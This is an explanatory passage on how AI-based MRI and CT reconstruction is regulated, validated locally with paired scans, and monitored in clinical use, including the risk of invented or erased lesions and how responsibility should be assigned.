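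An FDA advisory committee had already asked for more direct evidence on generative devices. The FDA's questions to the committee mentioned SSIM as a known measure for generated images. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee recommended that evaluation before marketing include hallucination rates, error rates, error severity, uncertainty estimates and stress test results. It also wanted results for different populations and settings, tests on unusual cases, and a plan for monitoring devices after sale. This is close to the right list for reconstruction. But the committee only advises the FDA, and it did not define a hallucination rate for images, which needs to count invented and erased lesions separately.

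It is also unclear how much of this would apply to reconstruction. The agency's briefing for the meeting, FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), describes a hallucination as false content generated to fulfil a user's prompt. That description fits chatbots but not MRI reconstruction, which involves no prompt. A discussion paper from August 2026, quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), defines generative AI more broadly, as models that imitate the characteristics of their input data to produce "derived synthetic content", including images. A diffusion model that fills in missing k-space arguably does this, but a U-Net trained on squared error may not count, although it can also erase a lesion.

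The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) to collect comments on assessing risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The agency stresses on its page for the paper that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The law firm Covington describes the proposed risk framework in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under this framework, risk rises with how strongly the software directs an action and with the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause.

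A reconstruction network would rate low on the first scale because it only supplies an image, yet radiologists use that image to check everything else. A doctor can compare a chatbot's diagnosis with the scan, but may have nothing to check a faulty scan against. A framework for imaging should therefore also consider how easily the user could notice an error.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitors the product well afterwards. This is reasonable for software whose mistakes come to light in use, but it works poorly for erased lesions because they are rarely discovered. *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that the FDA's questions drew more than 500 comments, with competing advice.

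### Updates without a new review

A network can also change after clearance. In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer agree on future updates with the agency in advance. Changes covered by the plan need no new submission, but other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. In May 2026, the FDA cleared an imaging tool from Subtle Medical together with such a plan.

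These plans can make products safer. A vendor that discovers a weakness on one make of scanner can retrain the network and release the better version without waiting months for another review. The protection depends on the test each update must pass. If the plan requires only that average PSNR not fall, an update that makes images slightly smoother but adds a false lesion could pass, as in the earlier PSNR example. It would be much better to require that every version be tested on the same set of scans with known small lesions.

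Updates also limit how long other evidence remains valid. A hospital that relies on a published study should check which software version the study used.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no predicate system of this kind. Its Medical Device Regulation puts MRI scanners in class IIa and CT scanners, which emit ionising radiation, in class IIb. Reconstruction software built into a scanner takes the scanner's class, while separate software that informs diagnosis is in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, audits the manufacturer and reviews its technical files. For class IIa, it reviews the files for only a sample of devices. The manufacturer must provide a clinical evaluation, but this can rely on published studies or on data from an equivalent device.

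On paper, the European regulation requires more clinical evidence than a 510(k) with general indications. Buyers can see less of that evidence, however, because the regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. A European hospital must therefore ask the vendor for the evidence, or look up the American 510(k) summary if the same version is sold in the United States.

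The EU's AI Act will add requirements on training data, documentation and human oversight for AI in devices that a notified body must assess. Under the law as adopted in 2024, these requirements apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. Either way, a product on sale in December 2026 does not have to meet them yet, so its CE mark, the sign of European conformity, is not evidence that it does.

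Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices as well as those with its own mark, so many reconstruction products reach British hospitals based on the European assessment. Its regulator, the MHRA, is also considering new rules for generative AI. RAPS reported in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* that British and American officials discussed frameworks better suited to these products at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

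### How much to test before clearance

There is a serious case for the present approach. Delfino and colleagues give three reasons: similar products should face similar requirements, the law asks the FDA to choose the least burdensome route, and numerical measures can sometimes replace clinical tests. An MRI scanner has hundreds of uses, and a reader study for each would keep useful products off the market for years. Hospitals have used products based on learned models since 2018, mostly at modest acceleration. The radiologists who reviewed 93 studies of certified tools think fabricated structure is probably rare, and there are few reports of injured patients.

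The small number of reports is the weakest part of this argument. Manufacturers have to monitor adverse events, but erased lesions mostly go unnoticed. Invented structure can be discovered. Delfino and colleagues cite the case of a 30-year-old man whose hip scan, reconstructed with neural networks, falsely showed damaged cartilage. The error could be identified only because other evidence was available.

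The argument about burden is stronger, but it applies to testing every use and doesn't rule out testing two or three in which a small error would change treatment. Jensen and colleagues needed only three readers and 161 metastases to detect a loss that didn't show in the ratings. By the earlier estimate for brain metastases, finding all of about 60 small lesions on the fast scans would put the share lost below roughly 5%, so five such tests would need about 300 lesions. That is a substantial study, but a large manufacturer could manage it, and the results would serve every hospital that buys the product.

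Some of the work requires no new patients. Siemens already had full scans to pair with its simulated fast ones, so it could have used sFRC to search those pairs for local differences and shown the flagged patches to radiologists. The FDA doesn't require this check. Its staff developed sFRC, but Kc and colleagues state that their article doesn't represent the agency's views or policy. It would be premature to require a particular flag rate for clearance, since the error rates of sFRC are still unknown, but it would be reasonable to ask manufacturers to do the check.

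It is harder to justify requiring tests on every unfamiliar type of patient and scanner. A manufacturer could test only the types its product is intended for and list the others on the label as untested. Recording patients' age and sex would be a start, because without age, for example, nobody can check whether the network does worse in children. Many clinical studies routinely report such figures in aggregate, which privacy rules allow.

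Xia and colleagues suggest that measurements of hallucination could be used to set the minimum data a network receives, such as the lowest permitted dose for PET denoising. MRI acceleration could be limited in the same way. If readers still found 4 mm metastases at fourfold acceleration but began to miss them at sixfold, the label could limit scans for metastases to fourfold and allow faster scans when small lesions don't matter. The vendor could still sell the product, and technicians would know when to use a slower scan.

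## Checking images and monitoring the model in clinical use

Public summaries rarely show whether a cleared product preserves small lesions, so a hospital that buys the product has to check for itself. The best time to check is before switching over, while staff still do conventional scans routinely.

### Testing on local patients

The hospital gives each patient the fast scan as well as the usual examination. White, Shur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative image quality metrics enable resource-efficient quality control*, did this with 58 patients who were having MRI of the rectum at a London cancer hospital. They made the two scans one after the other at the same slice positions, and gave most patients a drug to keep the bowel still. The fast scan, which used Deep Resolve, took about 1.5 to 2.6 minutes, and the standard scan took 4 to 8.4 minutes.

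At those speeds, adding the fast scan to 300 examinations would take 7 to 13 hours of scanner time. After the switch, the extra scan would be the slow one, and 300 pairs would take 20 to 42 hours.

The number of pairs depends on the error rate the hospital can tolerate. If that rate is p, the number of error-free cases needed to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

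| Tolerable error rate | Cases needed if none has an error | Cases needed if one has an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A tool can make no errors in 300 cases and still have a true error rate of about 1%. Allowing no errors also makes the test hard to pass. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the tolerable 1%, would make at least one error in 78% of tests with 299 cases. A hospital should plan for more than the minimum of 299 cases and decide beforehand how many errors it will accept.

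The sample size for detecting erased structure is the number of lesions rather than the number of patients. If one patient in ten has a small lesion, 300 patients provide only 30 lesions. Even if all 30 remain visible, the tool could be erasing up to 9.5% of such lesions, so the hospital should include patients with known small lesions. The calculation also assumes that readers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the upper limit on the error rate from 300 cases with no detected errors rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

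The result applies only to the settings tested. White and colleagues' product offers low, medium and high denoising, and a technician who is running late may be tempted to scan faster. The hospital should therefore test the fastest scan it intends to use, then lock the acceleration factor and the denoising strength. It should keep using the conventional scan for patients unlike those in the test, such as children, until it has tested the tool on them too.

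### Checks when reading a scan

Once the conventional scan is gone, a radiologist who sees something suspicious can still check it in several ways:

1. Read the label. Every processed image should carry the software version, acceleration factor and denoising strength, because software built into a scanner may run without any visible sign.
2. Open the unenhanced image, if the system keeps one, and see whether the finding was there before processing.
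3. Look at the neighbouring slices. With slices 3 mm thick, a real 6 mm lesion should appear in at least two of them. A real 2 mm lesion may appear in only one, so this check is weakest for the smallest findings.
4. Look at the other sequences. Agreement is weaker evidence if the same network processed them all.
5. Repeat the scan conventionally if treatment depends on the answer.

The hospital should also save the raw data, at least until the doctors have made their decision. Without it, nobody can check data consistency or try a different reconstruction.

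These checks all start from something visible, so they work much better for invented structure than for erased structure. Suppose 1,000 patients are scanned and 20 of the scans show a suspicious spot. Repeating those 20 scans will settle whether the spots are real, but finding erased lesions could mean repeating the other 980 as well.

The decision to rescan for erased structure has to be based on something other than the suspect image. A hospital could require a conventional scan when surgery depends on there being no metastases, or when the image doesn't explain the patient's symptoms. It could also require one when a known lesion disappears on the first accelerated scan, before anyone concludes that treatment has worked; this would have caught the vanished micrometastases.

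### Whether radiologists recognise fabricated content

The largest recent reader studies used entirely synthetic images rather than real images with a single false lesion. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of images without knowing that ChatGPT had made some of them. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they distinguished them from real ones with an average accuracy of 75%. Individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference.

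A second study, by Cronshaw and Williams, gave similar results with 182 radiologists and 30 images. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, the radiologists recognised 75% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones and were about equally confident about both. Only 24% of the answers on the most convincing fake, a head CT, were correct.

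Such accuracy is of little use for flagging rare synthetic images. If one image in 1,000 were synthetic, radiologists with these success rates would wrongly suspect about 166 of the 999 real images and miss the synthetic one a quarter of the time.

A small false lesion in an otherwise real scan is probably harder to recognise than a fully generated image. Mickael Tordjman, who led the X-ray study, lists signs such as overly smooth bones and overly symmetrical lungs, which a local error wouldn't produce. In the closest test to this case, two experts did no better than guessing when errors were planted in small patches of brain MRI. A hospital should therefore rely on cross-checks rather than a radiologist's sense that an image looks wrong.

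### How far radiologists defer to software

A July 2026 study led by Adnan Taib at the University of Nottingham measured how mammogram readers perform when detection software is wrong. In the test set of 60 mammograms, the software missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). On the cancers the software missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* A typical reader therefore found about ten of these 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the software.

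False alarms seem to have done less harm. On one normal mammogram, the software marked three spots. Six of ten readers had marked a false finding there without AI, but only two did with it. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes their advice that vendors should prioritize reducing missed cancers.

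The study shows that radiologists can overlook a cancer they would otherwise have found. The software was wrong in almost half of the cases, so the study doesn't show that AI lowers sensitivity in ordinary screening. The radiologists still had the true mammogram and could have overruled the software. A radiologist can't do this if a reconstruction network has erased the lesion from the image itself. Detection software that reads the same image will probably find nothing either, and the radiologist may mistake this for independent confirmation.

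### Software that reads the image next

Radiomics software measures the brightness, shape and texture of an organ or lesion, and researchers use these measurements to predict, for example, how aggressive a tumour is. Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Robustness of MRI Radiomic Features in Four Abdominal Organs*, scanned 37 volunteers at normal and higher speed, with and without learned reconstruction. They compared 107 features with those from the conventional scan, scoring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. On ordinary T2-weighted images with hand-corrected outlines, agreement averaged 0.59 with learned reconstruction alone, 0.61 with the faster scan alone and 0.52 with both.

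These values are low, but the network may not be the main cause. The four scans did not include a second conventional one, so nobody knows how well two of those would have agreed. The measure also depends on how much people differ from each other:

agreement ≈ variance between people / (variance between people + variance between scans)

If the two variances are equal, the agreement is 0.5. In a group whose standard deviation between people is twice as large, the same scanner differences give an agreement of 4/5 = 0.8. The volunteers had no serious abdominal disease, so their organs probably differed less than those of patients.

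*Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on CT radiomics reproducibility* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of repeated scans by reconstructing the same low-dose CT scan in several ways. The study measured features of lung nodules in 94 patients. Agreement with the hospital's usual method was 0.950, 0.938 and 0.933 for a network at low, medium and high strength, and 0.943 for filtered back projection, the older method. So the network altered the features about as much as an ordinary change of method, and stronger denoising altered them more. The study excluded patients whose largest lesion was under 6 mm, so we can't tell from it what happens to the smallest nodules.

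Before the switch, a hospital can run each of its analysis programs on both scans of every pair. This reveals the average shift in a measurement, which is easy to correct, and how much the shift varies between patients, which is harder to correct. Suppose a program measures the thalamus as 4% larger on fast scans, with a standard deviation of 2% between patients. With fifty pairs, the hospital could estimate the average shift to within about 0.6%. After correction, an individual's measurement could still be off by 4%, far more than a healthy brain shrinks in a year. So patients in long-term follow-up should have both scans at the visit when the hospital switches, to give later fast scans a matching baseline.

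The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for US radiologists, adopted its first general recommendations on imaging AI in 2026. The ACR advises hospitals testing analysis software on local data to include AI-processed images where relevant. It also wants medical physicists to assess how changes to scan protocols or hardware affect that software.

### Periodic paired scans

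After the switch, the hospital should keep making a few paired scans. White and colleagues used their first 50 patients' scores as a baseline and plotted each later patient's average score on a control chart. A score more than two standard deviations from the baseline mean is a warning. Staff then investigate if the score is more than three standard deviations from the mean, if two patients in a row are more than two away, or if four in a row are more than one away. If the scores are normally distributed, about one patient in 22 will trigger a warning by chance.

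To test the chart, White and colleagues reconstructed the raw data of 20 patients again with stronger denoising, weaker denoising or an extra filter. Scores that compare the fast image with the standard one, such as PSNR and SSIM, detected these changes. Scores calculated from the fast image alone were less sensitive, so a hospital can't stop making pairs of images and expect to monitor the model as well.

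The chart detects wrong settings well but not lost lesions. White and colleagues calculated the scores in a central region of 214 by 214 pixels and averaged them over 21 to 33 slices, so losing a small lesion in one slice would hardly change the average. Radiologists therefore need to compare the pairs too.

Even with readers who make no mistakes, checking a few pairs can reliably reveal only common errors. Checking five pairs a month, or 60 a year, gives a 95% chance of including at least one case of an error that affects 5% of patients, but only a 45% chance for an error that affects 1%.

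Software can check every scan for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest version records the scanner, coil, protocol, software version and patient's age, and sends a warning if any of them falls outside what the hospital tested. This will catch an adult protocol used on a child while the child is still in the scanner, but it won't detect a rare disease.

### Rechecking after an update

*Reproducibility and quality assurance in MRI* warns that the vendor's routine checks may be ineffective after major software updates. It also notes that artefacts from AI reconstruction are becoming harder for people to see.

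A hospital that has kept raw data can run a better check by reconstructing the same scans with the old and new versions. The two images line up exactly, which makes methods such as sFRC practical. The test set should include known small lesions and a conventional scan of each patient, which can reveal any lesion that both versions erase.

A hospital that wants to be able to repeat a reconstruction has to arrange this in advance. White and colleagues saved the raw data immediately after each examination and could repeat the reconstruction only with the manufacturer's tools. A purchase contract should therefore guarantee access to those tools and notice of every update.

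### Incident reports and Assess-AI

Xia and colleagues point out that the US doesn't require continuous monitoring of AI performance in radiology practice. They want hospitals to document hallucinations and report them through the existing system for monitoring devices after sale. A useful report would include the raw data, the processed image, the settings, the software version and a conventional rescan. Hospitals can't calculate an error rate from the number of reports, and most reports will probably concern invented structure.

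ACR's Assess-AI registry monitors AI tools in routine use. According to the *Assess-AI FAQs*, a hospital submits the tool's results and the radiologists' reports with identifying details removed. A language model extracts the finding from each report, such as whether the patient has a brain haemorrhage. The registry then calculates how often the tool and the radiologist agree, and compares the hospital with others.

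ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) lists 12 supported uses, including haemorrhage, pneumothorax and bone age. None is reconstruction, which produces no finding to compare with the report. If a reconstruction network erases a small haemorrhage, the detection software and the radiologist will probably both report none, and the registry will record their agreement as a success.

Assess-AI also tracks scanners, protocols and software versions, so it might show that agreement fell on one scanner after an update. A hospital could also compare how often its radiologists report a disease before and after the switch to the new tool, but this would reliably detect only a large drop. Suppose 10% of patients have metastases and the new tool hides a tenth of these cases, so the reported rate falls to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the hospital would need about 13,500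 patients before the switch and as many after it. Any change in the mix of patients could hide or imitate this fall.

### Who is responsible

Under the ACR's recommendations, practices and the physicians who use AI are ultimately responsible and liable for the resulting care. However, the recommendations exclude AI used in image acquisition or reconstruction, such as MRI acceleration and CT reconstruction. They define reconstruction as making images from raw data, so it is unclear whether they cover separate software that enhances finished images. They also state that they don't set a legal standard of care.

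The same rule would suit reconstruction poorly. The ACR expects a qualified user to be able to judge whether the software's output is valid, but a radiologist often can't judge this for a scan without another image to compare it with.

Assigning responsibility by what each party can control would be fairer. Radiologists should answer for the checks available to them, such as ordering a conventional scan when the hospital's rules call for one. The hospital decided to stop making conventional images, so it should answer for the local test, the limits on speed and denoising, the stored data and the rules for rescanning. The manufacturer keeps its legal duties for the device. If a lesion left no trace in the image and no rule called for a second scan, the radiologist could not reasonably have found it. The hospital should then review its decision to give such patients only the fast scan.

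ACR also advises practices to decide who has the authority to take a tool out of use, and to consider specific rules for when to do so. For example, a hospital could suspend a reconstruction tool for a type of examination after one confirmed case in which it erased a lesion that would have changed treatment. The hospital would then return to the conventional scan, reconstruct the saved data with other methods and recall recent patients whose treatment had depended on a negative result.
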